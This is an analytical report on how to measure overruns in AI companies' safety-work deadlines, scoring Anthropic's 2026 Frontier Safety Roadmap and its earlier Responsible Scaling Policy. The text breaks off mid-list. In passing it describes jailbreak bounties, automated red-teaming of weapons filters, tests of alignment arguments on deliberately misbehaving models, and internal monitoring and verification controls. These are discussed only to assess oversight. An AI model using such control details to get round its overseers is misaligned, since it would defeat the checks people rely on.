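# How accurate are AI companies' dates for finishing safety tests and safeguards?

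## Safety dates at AI companies, and how an overrun is measured

Companies that build advanced AI models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also work to keep those models from causing serious harm. They test new models for dangerous abilities, build filters and security measures, write policies on what they will do if a test goes badly, and publish reports on the results. They often announce when a piece of this work will be finished. For example, a company may say that it will complete a security project by 1 July, publish a policy before a summit, or resume a halted training run once a new safeguard works. Such a date is both a promise and a forecast that anyone can later compare with what happened. Researchers have scored what companies promise and how much of it they can show they have done, but there appears to be no public tally of how late the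 work was. A comparison therefore has to start with individual dates and rules for counting them.

### The work, and which of it gets a date

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has a dangerous ability or behaves dangerously. Testers might check how much a model helps someone with little training develop a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a computer network on its own. A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk, such as a filter that blocks requests about weapons, a monitoring system, or tighter security around a model's weights. The weights are the files of numbers that hold what the model learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model.

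A safety framework sets out which risks a company tests for and what it will do once a model crosses some threshold of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review that independent experts write for governments, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them during 2025. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. A system card, which Google calls a model card, is the report on tests and safeguards that a company publishes with a model.

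Most of this work is tied to an event, with no date set in advance. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine had rules on when to evaluate a model, typically before release, during training and again after release. Safeguards follow a similar pattern. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development. Safeguards required before release have no deadline until the company chooses a release date, which then becomes the deadline. System cards get their deadlines the same way.

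AI companies mostly set calendar dates for projects broader than any one model. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, gave a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a policy proposal on embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee). The deadline was 1 January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and 1 July 2027 for a broad upgrade of the company's security. Frameworks can also have calendar dates, usually set by a government or a summit.

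Pauses are an awkward case because a company may halt a training run or hold back a model until it has certain safeguards in place, without setting an end date. Any estimate of how long such a pause will last is therefore an estimate of how long the safeguards will take to build.

### Promises, deadlines and private plans

The dates in Anthropic's Roadmap are voluntary public promises that the company can change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the goals as non-binding. Anthropic wrote that it would try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", and it keeps a log of changes, but nobody outside the company can enforce the dates.

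Other dates come from outside the company. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies committed to publishing a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The shared deadline was voluntary, and the companies did not all have the same time to meet it. According to METR, four more companies joined after the Seoul summit. The UK government published its page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and last added names to it on 7 February 2025, days before the summit in France opened. A company that signed in the last few months was forecasting over a much shorter period than one that signed in Seoul.

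Companies can be penalized for missing legal deadlines. California's SB 53, in force since 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it, and a system card can serve as that report. If such a developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Under the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Time is counted from when the company discovers the incident. Only the company knows when that was, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so an outsider could not work out whether a company had met the 15-day deadline.

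Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model that the Act covers, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

Companies also set internal dates that they never meant to publish. A schedule may give testers one week with a new model, and outsiders learn of it only because employees talk to a reporter or a document leaks. These dates can show pressure that a public roadmap would hide, but they are hard to score. Readers seldom know when managers set the date, whether they considered it firm, or what work it covered, and schedules that went smoothly presumably leak less often. Regulators see some private plans directly, but under the European code, signatories and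 the AI Office treat information about future developments as subject to change.

### Who relies on the dates, and what gives way

Regulators use these dates to judge what a company will have in place by the time a more capable model arrives. If a safeguard promised for spring is finished in autumn, a regulator who planned around spring has unknowingly accepted half a year of extra risk. Anthropic named policymakers and customers among the intended readers of its Roadmap. A business deciding whether to use a model for sensitive work would want to know when better security will exist.

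Staff also rely on these dates, perhaps more than anyone. Many of Anthropic's goals need several departments to work together, and the company hopes a public date will be a "forcing function" that makes them do so. All full-time employees can read an unredacted version, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in the company's governance.

A company's past overruns can help people judge how long a pause will last. If a company halts training and expects to finish the missing safeguard in four weeks, but its earlier safeguards took about twice as long as planned, eight weeks is a better guess, provided the new work resembles the old. Investors, customers waiting for the model and governments considering a pause of their own would plan differently for eight weeks than for four.

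When safety work runs late and a release date is near, a company can delay the release, release on time and finish the safeguard afterwards, or cut the work to fit, for example by testing for five days instead of the planned fifteen. If it delays the release, the public waits longer for a product but nobody is at greater risk. If it finishes the safeguard after release, people use the model without a protection that the company thought it needed. If it cuts the work, the quality of the test suffers, but there is no delay to record.

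On paper, a release should wait if the safety work is late. Under the Seoul commitments, a company will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its own thresholds. METR found conditions for stopping a release in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared, and conditions for stopping development in eight. The wording is often looser than those counts suggest. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also scored twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as a pause in development. According to GovAI, when Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and introduced the Roadmap, it dropped its own commitment to pause, arguing that some commitments make sense only if other companies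 match them. A company's framework therefore does not settle whether it will delay a release when safety work is late, so a record of lateness should include the release date next to the date of the safety work.

### Slip and the overrun ratio

Measuring an overrun requires three dates: the date the company made the promise (P), the target date (T), and the date it finished (A).

The slip is the number of days between target and completion, A minus T. It is the figure that matters to anyone who is waiting. But a slip of thirty days means one thing for a job planned at two weeks and another for a job planned at a year, so a second measure puts the delay in proportion:

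overrun ratio = (A − P) / (T − P)

The overrun ratio is the time the work took divided by the time the company allowed, both counted from the day of the promise. A ratio of 1 means the company finished on the due date, 2 means it took twice as long as promised, and anything below 1 means it finished early.

In this invented example, a company promises on 1 March to finish four pieces of safety work by 30 April, so it has allowed 60 days for each.

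| Invented task | What happened | Slip | Overrun ratio | On time by original date? | On time by revised date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons test | Finished 28 April | 2 days early | 58/60 = 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse filter | Finished 29 June | 60 days | 120/60 = 2.0 | No | No |
| Monitoring system | Re-dated to 31 July, finished that day | 92 days | 152/60 = 2.53 | No | Yes |
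| Staff vetting scheme | Company dropped it on 31 May | None | None | No | Left out |

By the original dates, the company finished one of its four tasks on time. By the revised dates, and leaving out the dropped task, it finished two of three on time. Both figures are correct, so a press officer and a critic could each accurately quote a different one. Most of the difference comes from the revised dates, which by themselves raise the share from one in four to two in four. Leaving out the dropped task without changing the dates raises it to one in three.

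Original dates are the better main measure. Measured against revised dates, a company could always be on time by changing each date shortly before the task falls due. This does happen, though the reasons may be good. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved a security milestone from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it wanted the staff to work on another security goal. Revised dates are still useful because each is a new forecast made with better knowledge. If the invented company had re-dated its monitoring system on 20 April, its second forecast would have allowed 102 days for work that took 102 days, a ratio of exactly 1. That would suggest the company plans badly at the start of a project and well in the middle.

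The ratio also has weaknesses. It is very sensitive to small delays when the planned time is short. A promise made on Monday for Wednesday and kept on Friday has a ratio of 2, as bad as the misuse filter, though a two-day delay matters little. The ratio also depends on P, which is the day of the announcement, not the day work began. If a team has worked on a task for a year and then announces a date one month away, a delay that is small compared with the whole project will still give a large ratio. Some promises also concern work that already exists. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a statement from the end of the Seoul summit, asked leading developers to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". For a company that had published before it signed, A comes before P and the ratio is negative. Such a company should be left out of the count,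 because listing it as on time would credit it with a forecast it never made.

The three finished tasks have a mean ratio of 1.83 and a median of 2.0. A single very late task would raise the mean but not the median. When a company gives a loose date, such as "this spring" or "in the coming months", the scorer has to choose a day, and the last day the words allow is the fairest to the company.

People tend to expect their own task to take less time than similar tasks have taken, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, so ratios above 1 would be unsurprising. A ratio well below 1 can mean that the work went better than expected or that the company set a later date than it needed. A company that always allows a year for three months' work will have a perfect on-time rate but poor forecasts, and anyone who plans around them will wait unnecessarily.

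### Goals that are still open

By 15 May, the invented company had finished only the biological weapons test, at a ratio of 0.97, so an average over finished tasks would have shown a company that delivers slightly early. The other three tasks were already 75 days into work planned for 60, so their ratios would end up above 1.25 if they finished at all. Because punctual work enters the record first, an average over finished tasks makes almost any company look more punctual than it is, especially one whose goals are recent.

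Scorers can include goals that are still open, because each has taken at least the time elapsed so far. Statisticians call such observations censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis. Its best-known tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, tracks the share of cases that remain unfinished over time. On each day that a task finishes, the estimator multiplies that share by the fraction of tasks still in the pool that did not finish that day. A task that leaves the pool for another reason counts until the day it leaves.

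For the invented company, the estimate is made on 15 July, 136 days after the promise. The company finished one of its four open tasks on day 58, so the unfinished share fell to 3/4. It dropped the vetting scheme on day 91, which left two tasks in the pool. It finished the misuse filter, one of those two, on day 120, and the share fell to 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. By this estimate, about 38% of tasks like these are still open after twice the planned time, and the typical task takes 120 days. A plain average of only the two finished tasks would have given 89 days. Real goals have different planned lengths, so the overrun ratio can replace days on the time axis.

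The method assumes that a task dropped from the pool would otherwise have gone on much like those that stayed. This may be reasonable for a patient who moves to another city, but it is doubtful for a safety project, because managers are more likely to abandon work that is going badly. The estimate is then too optimistic. It can also be too pessimistic, when a company drops a goal because a better measure has made it pointless. It is safer to report dropped goals as a separate outcome. On 15 July, the invented company had finished two tasks, abandoned one and left one open, and with so few cases those counts are more useful than the curve.

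Counting goals that are completed early before their due date can inflate a company's on-time rate. Anthropic had three goals due on 1 January 2027. In October 2026 it reported that it had completed one of them, an automated way of finding holes in its own safeguards, and the other two remained open. If a scorer counts the early success now and leaves out the other two as not yet due, the on-time rate can only go up until January. Scoring goals by due date avoids this, because all three enter the count together in January, whatever their outcome. Leaving out unfinished work can also distort the record long after a deadline, as with the frameworks promised in Seoul. In late 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI. An average delay over the published frameworks would leave out these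 six companies.

### What counts as finished

All of this assumes that A is known, but A is often the least certain of the three days. It depends on a completion test, which is the stated condition for counting the work as done, and many promises don't include one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the US government had obtained from them, beginning in 2023. The commitments offered no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. Companies scored 53% on average, but only 17% on protecting model weights. The scores count only what the companies themselves had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. The paper recommends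 that a commitment name its goal and the evidence that would show completion. Stelling and colleagues found that the commitments in the frameworks are also often too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company kept them. The median framework score was 18% and the best was 34%. They also noticed that companies tend to promise to "develop" a mitigation, which a company can say it is doing from the first day of work.

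Anthropic's goals are more specific than most, but some are still open to interpretation. Its security upgrade will count as achieved when the company has completed "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Setting that threshold at 60% rather than 90% could make the upgrade on time instead of months late.

Even when a task is clear, its completion date may not be. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of finished and altered goals, includes a promise made on 19 February 2026 to write an internal report on data retention by 1 April. The entry lists the report as finished on 29 March, which gives an overrun ratio of 0.93. But the entry's status is "Completed May 5, 2026", the day Anthropic announced that it would set no further goal on the subject. A scorer who used that date would get a ratio of 1.83, nearly twice as long as planned. The earlier date fits the target better, since the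 1 April deadline was for the report. Another goal in the archive was also due on 1 April, and Anthropic wrote that it had finished "by April 2nd", which could mean early, on time or one day late.

A scope cut is finishing on time by doing less than was promised. Neither measure shows it, because the slip is zero and the ratio is 1. Anthropic's archive has a partial case, which the company disclosed itself. One project was to build a small-scale version of its working environment under extreme security, including matching physical security controls. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal but had not focused on the physical controls, in favour of other work. The Roadmap entry had also set a narrower milestone for that date, an inventory of needed components with an analysis of costs and timelines, so whether Anthropic met the goal depends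 on which of the two is treated as the promise. A scorer can mark the goal as met, missed or met in part, and "met in part" is the most accurate label here. It is important to compare the outcome with the text as it stood on the day of the promise, because companies can later edit a goal as well as a date, which can make the goal easier to meet.

### Which dates companies publish, and how sure they sound

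No company publishes all its safety deadlines. Anthropic presents its Roadmap as covering "some of" its highest-priority goals, and the public version has redactions. In May 2026 it decided against a new dated goal on data retention because it thought its internal processes would move the work forward well enough. That may well be true, but it leaves the work with no public date that the company could miss. A company that publishes no dates can't publicly miss one, so comparisons between companies can count against the one that discloses the most.

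Companies choose which safety dates to announce, and it is hard to know which way this biases the results. Managers who fear embarrassment would publish only the goals they are sure of meeting, which would make the public record better than the private one. But a company that wants a date to put pressure on its own departments would publish the difficult goals, which are the most likely to slip. Both motives probably operate, and the published goals alone cannot show which is stronger. On-time rates for announced dates are therefore only a rough guide to unannounced work.

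Some promises come with a statement of confidence. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would finish its data retention report and had "moderate confidence" in its automated search for holes in its safeguards. Such statements can be scored for calibration, by checking whether events called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but only if the scorer assigns a number to words like "moderate". Six successes in ten would be perfect calibration if "moderate" means 60%, but overconfidence if it means 80%. A scorer who picks the number after seeing the results can therefore make the company look well or badly calibrated.

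One test that needs no probabilities is whether a company meets its high-confidence goals more often than its moderate-confidence goals. A scorer who assigns probabilities should fix them beforehand and can then use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the company met the goal, 0 if it did not). A goal forecast at 90% that fails scores 0.81, one forecast at 60% that fails scores 0.36, and lower scores are better. The scorer also has to establish whether "moderate confidence that we can achieve this goal" means by the target date or eventually, because a goal met four months late counts as a success only if it means eventually.

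All of these scores are imprecise because there are few goals. If a company expresses moderate confidence in three goals and meets two, the usual 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 9% to about 99%. Companies could help by giving numerical estimates. The European code already requires signatories to estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk, and lets them give ranges or probability distributions. That requirement covers dangerous abilities but not the date when the matching safeguards will be ready.

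## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap: dated goals and their outcomes in 2026

Anthropic publishes its target dates, outcomes and reasons for changing goals on two linked pages, so the Roadmap is unusually easy to score. By late November 2026, the company had closed seven dated goals and had five still open (Anthropic, 2026). Depending on the counting rules, it met between a third and all of the goals that had come due.

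### How the Roadmap works

Anthropic introduced the Roadmap with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced some of the company's firmer commitments with goals. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to "openly grade" its progress on them. Most of the goals concern security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making sure the models behave as intended) or policy. Each goal has a target date, and for some Anthropic also states how confident it is.

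Outside readers disagreed about how much this is worth. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. GovAI researchers also disliked the loss of firm commitments, but they thought concrete near-term goals made the company's progress easier to judge than the old policy's broad standards for future models. Under either view, the published goals can still be checked as forecasts, even if Anthropic later changes the plan.

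Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. It expects to have accomplished most of the Roadmap by then, and writes that "we hope and expect to meet these targets on time or ahead of schedule". If a safeguard slips from January to summer 2027, Anthropic's models could therefore gain the ability it was meant to contain before it is ready.

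### The seven closed goals

| Goal | Set on | Original target | Revised target | Stated confidence | Outcome | Slip from original target | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start security "moonshot" projects | 19 Feb | 1 April | None | High | Done by 2 April | 1 day at most | 1.02 at most |
| Internal report on data retention | 19 Feb | 1 April | None | High | Done 29 March | 3 days early | 0.93 |
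| Isolated environment, Phase 1 | 2 April | 15 May | 30 Sept | None stated | Reported done 30 Sept | 138 days | 4.21 |
| Policy roadmap | 19 Feb | 1 July | None | None stated | Document out 10 June, goal declared met by 8 July | 21 days early or 7 days late | 0.84 or 1.05 |
| Output-verification prototype | 2 April | 30 Sept | None | None stated | Reported done 30 Sept | 0 days | 1.00 |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 19 Feb | 1 Oct | None | Part high, part moderate | Retired 19 Oct, met in part | None | None |
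| Automated red-teaming | 19 Feb | 1 Jan 2027 | None | Moderate | Done 6 Oct | 87 days early | 0.72 |

Anthropic dates the first versions of its goals to 19 February, five days before the policy took effect. Counting from 24 February instead would change little. For example, the figure for the data-retention report would go from 0.93 to 0.92.

Anthropic uses the term "moonshots" for its most ambitious security research, which is meant to defend against attackers with the resources of a state. In February it listed seven candidate projects, including continuous vetting of staff in sensitive jobs and tools that flag unusual behaviour on its systems. It promised to start one to three projects by 1 April and to set dated goals for each. By 2 April it had started two.

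One goal was a small-scale version of Anthropic's working environment under extreme security, with networks cut off from the outside. Phase 1, due by 15 May, was an inventory of the components needed and a first analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, 33 days into the 43-day plan, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September to prioritise its broad security upgrade, which it thought would do more for safety in the meantime. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

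Both points are plausible. In April, Anthropic had warned that it might set the project aside for other work, depending on what Phase 1 found, but it then postponed Phase 1 itself. The work took 181 days instead of 43, a ratio of 4.2, by far the worst in the table. That figure measures calendar time, and the job may have needed no more effort than planned once staff returned to it, but anyone counting on the May date still had to wait until autumn. The project does seem to have led to further work, since Anthropic said in October that it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future.

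The other moonshot was a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that a checker can confirm which set of weights produced them. The signatures would reveal whether an attacker had secretly swapped or altered the model. Anthropic reported that its prototype worked on production systems and that it had started signing all its internal model traffic, which had already exposed one rare and harmless fault. It also renamed the project "inference verification" because, it said, the old name suggested a narrower approach than it believed necessary. It's unclear whether the prototype proves where an output came from, as promised in the April text, or only gives strong evidence. Anthropic counted the goal as fully met, though it wrote that it had "broadly achieved" it, and there is no public test to check this against.

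**Policy.** Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, 21 days before this goal was due on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic didn't write in its change log that the framework fulfilled the goal until 8 July, so the log alone would make the goal look a week late.

The framework fits fairly well with Anthropic's promise of ambitious proposals in which requirements rise with risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework includes mandatory outside testing in four risk areas and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.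 The goal also included managing risks "globally", whereas Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework "primarily with the US federal government in mind" and encouraged other governments to adapt it. Since Anthropic had promised only to develop and share proposals, it is fair to count the goal as met.

**Automated red-teaming.** Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders combined. This is the only closed goal with a clear public measurement. Between 20 April and 11 September, the company ran bounties against the filters that block requests about biological weapons. It then tested its automated system on the same eight questions and the same three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission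 in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

This is strong evidence, but the February text described filters for both chemical and biological weapons, and the published comparison covers only biological ones. Hundreds of people might also find a wider variety of jailbreaks between them than the machine did, even though it beat the best human entry in each contest. Anthropic judged its findings "more substantial in aggregate", the test it had set, and plans a longer account. Outsiders could check the claim if that account includes the number of distinct jailbreaks found by each side.

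**Claude's Constitution.** This document describes the character and principles that Anthropic wants its models to have. The goal combined several promises, due on 1 October:

- keep the public version up to date;
- regularly check a sample of training data against it;
- assess each new model's behaviour, partly with interpretability (methods that look inside a model to see how it produces its answers);
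- thoroughly red-team the company's arguments that its models are aligned.

On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. The company had kept the document current and used interpretability in all its recent system cards. It had tested its arguments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had started the checks on training data but stopped running them routinely because they found nothing its existing reviews had missed.

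The dropped check was designed to catch only problems that Claude itself could detect, so finding nothing new could mean that the data was clean or that Claude had missed problems. Dropping it may still have been a good use of staff time. The shortfall in red-teaming is simpler, because Anthropic acknowledged that its work was less thorough than it had promised. The company said it wanted to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. In late November, alignment was the only one of the four areas without a dated goal, apart from a standing promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of certain events.

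### On-time rates

Six goals had come due by 4 December 2026. The automated red-teaming goal is not among them, because it was not due until January.

| Way of counting | On time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original dates, doubtful cases in Anthropic's favour | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Original dates, doubtful cases against Anthropic | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Revised dates, doubtful cases in Anthropic's favour | 5 of 6 | 83% |
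| Revised dates, retired goal left out | 5 of 5 | 100% |

Two cases are doubtful. Anthropic may have started the moonshot projects on 1 April or a day later, and the result for the policy goal depends on whether we use the date of the document or of the company's verdict on it. The document's date is the better choice, and a possible one-day delay in choosing research projects harmed nobody, so four out of six is the most reasonable figure. Adding the early red-teaming success now would raise it to five out of seven, or 71%.

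All of these figures are based on Anthropic's view that it finished Phase 1 on 30 September. If the missing physical controls mean the goal was only partly met, the rate by revised dates also falls to four out of six.

Most of the goals had very short delays. With the June date used for the policy goal, the five goals that came due and were completed have a median overrun ratio of 1.0 and a mean of 1.6. The mean is higher only because of Phase 1, which finished four and a half months after its May date.

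Six goals are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With four successes, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 22% to about 96%. That range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the goals are independent, but three of them belong to the same security programme and one staffing decision can affect several at once. The goals also differ greatly in difficulty. Writing an internal report in six weeks is much easier than building new security technology, so a company could improve its rate just by publishing more reports.

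### Stated confidence and results

Anthropic stated its confidence for four of the seven closed goals. It was highly confident that it would start the moonshots and write the data-retention report. It started the moonshots at most a day late and finished the report three days early. It was moderately confident about automated red-teaming, because it considered this a research problem on which progress "may be hard to predict", and it met that goal nearly three months early.

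For its Constitution goal, Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability work, partly because the techniques might take longer than the time available before a release, but by its own account that work succeeded. It had high confidence in the other parts of the alignment assessments, which on a plain reading include the red-teaming that fell short. It did foresee the difficulty, writing in February that its exercises up to then were limited and that it would need more of them before it could call the red-teaming thorough.

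A simplified scoring would count the Constitution as one moderate-confidence goal that failed. Anthropic would then have met both of its high-confidence goals and one of its two moderate-confidence goals. This would be weak evidence of good judgement, because a single failure striking one of the four goals at random would land on a moderate-confidence goal half the time. Two successes in two attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%.

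Anthropic stated no confidence level for the Phase 1 date. An estimate based on technical difficulty would probably have missed the problem anyway, because an inventory and a cost analysis are not hard research. The date moved because Anthropic preferred to use its resources elsewhere, so a useful forecast would have had to include the chance that managers would change their minds. GovAI has suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. A minimum for Phase 1 might have protected the date, though possibly by taking resources from security work that Anthropic considered more urgent.

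### Anthropic as its own judge

Anthropic sets the goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses what to redact, which GovAI described as the company "grading its own homework". Its assessments for 2026 do not look especially generous. Anthropic admitted that its red-teaming of alignment arguments was less extensive than intended and that it had neglected physical security controls, and an outsider would have had trouble discovering either. But readers learn of a shortfall only if the company notices it and chooses to mention it.

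The Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. The report must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but this review is not about "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic keeps a Roadmap without checking whether its automated system outperforms the bounty hunters.

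Embedded evaluators could fill that gap. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that such evaluators can verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic published its verdicts on the moonshots, the red-teaming and the Constitution four days later, so METR is very unlikely to have checked them thoroughly beforehand. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and it is not yet known whether they will review Roadmap grades.

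Anthropic also redacts some details to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable for a document about security weaknesses. But if the company made a redacted part of a goal easier, readers of the public page might not be able to tell. Employees are better placed to object because they can read the full version.

The public record also contains small faults that matter for scoring:

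- **A wrong date.** On 5 May, Anthropic logged the new deadline for Phase 1 as 30 September. In June, the list of current goals published by Anthropic (2026) still had 15 September as one of the two moonshot dates. The company corrected the mistake on 29 July, after 85 days, and logged the correction. Measured against the wrong date, Phase 1 would be 15 days late even after the revision. The archive now has only 30 September for the May version, so it is not an exact copy of what readers saw at the time.
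- **A looser promise.** In February, Anthropic undertook to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Since July, the 90 days have run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a company normally writes the text before it trains and deploys a model on it, so the clock now starts later.
- **A missing version.** On 19 October, Anthropic added two areas to its broad security upgrade, the physical security of datacentres and the security of its computing platform. It left the target date unchanged, which makes the goal more ambitious. The archive has no copy of the earlier wording, although Anthropic says it moves goals there once it has "meaningfully modified" them.
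- **Late results.** Anthropic recorded the two moonshot goals as complete on 30 September and red-teaming as complete on 6 October, but it reported all three on 19 October. For almost three weeks after the September deadline, the public Roadmap did not tell outsiders whether the company had met it.

These faults don't affect the overall picture much, and Anthropic disclosed most of the changes itself. But they give anyone who scores the Roadmap a good reason to save dated copies.

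### The five open goals

The Roadmap's next deadlines fall close together. This table gives the position on 4 December 2026.

| Open goal | Target | What would count as done | Time used by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 Dec 2026 | Published proposal on evaluators' funding, access and independence | 46 of 57 days |
| Automated attack investigations | 1 Jan 2027 | System that investigates misuse effectively with little or no human help | 288 of 316 days |
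| "Eyes on everything" monitoring | 1 Jan 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development work, which AI then searches for threats | 288 of 316 days |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 Jan 2027 | Published proposal, or an explanation of why there is none | 46 of 88 days |
| Broad security upgrade | 1 July 2027 | "Strong majority" of a list of improvements | 288 of 497 days |

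The two policy goals date from 19 October. The other three appear to date from February, since Anthropic has never logged their addition.

By 4 December, with eleven days to go, Anthropic did not appear to have published a separate proposal on embedded evaluators, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) suggested five principles for AI legislation, including embedded evaluators. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants developers to give independent evaluators access close to an employee's, so that they can check what the safety measures are and how the company applies them. Anthropic could decide that the essay fulfils the goal, much as it decided in July that an existing document fulfilled the earlier policy goal. That would be generous,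 because the goal is a proposal on how governments can support such access, including who pays the evaluators and what protects their independence, and Amodei called his principles an "early outline". If Anthropic counts the essay, a scorer should check it against those points.

Amodei's essay is also relevant to the goal due on 15 January. He proposed a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. He also wanted authorities to be able to stop the training of models whose safeguards do not match their abilities. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The January goal would be difficult to miss because Anthropic can meet it either by publishing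 a proposal or by explaining why it has not. The follow-up to the data-retention report was similar. Anthropic had until 11 May to set a new goal or decline to, and it declined on 5 May. Such deadlines oblige a company to make a public decision, but meeting them is weak evidence that it can deliver safeguards on time.

The two engineering goals due on 1 January are a better test because both require working systems, and Anthropic will have had more than ten months for each. But neither has a measurement like the 24 contests in the red-teaming goal. The attack investigations should be "effective", at first for cyber attacks on some of the company's products, and the monitoring should be "comprehensive". Anthropic could make it easier to check whether it met these goals by reporting, for example, the share of known attacks the system found without human help and the share of development work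 the central records cover.

Eleven goals will have come due by 16 January 2027. If Anthropic meets all the new ones, its on-time rate by original dates will be nine out of eleven, or 82%, again counting doubtful cases in its favour. If it misses every goal that is still open, the rate will be five out of eleven, or 45%.

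## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: deadlines from 2023 to 2025

Before Anthropic had a Roadmap, it put its safety deadlines in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and few of them were calendar dates. The company mostly promised to have a safeguard or a definition ready before it trained or released a model with certain dangerous abilities. It is supposed to hold the model back until that work is done, but it can still go ahead without it, rewrite the promise, or decide that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic rewrote its promises several times between 2024 and 2026, and critics accused it of doing so to escape them.

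### The 2023 policy

Version 1.0 of the policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). ASL-1 is for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at that level. A model reaches ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic thought it too early to define ASL-4 and only guessed at what it might involve.

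The main deadlines were these:

- test models for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and also every three months;
- define ASL-4 abilities, and tests that give early warning of them, before training any model past the point where it triggers the ASL-3 tests;
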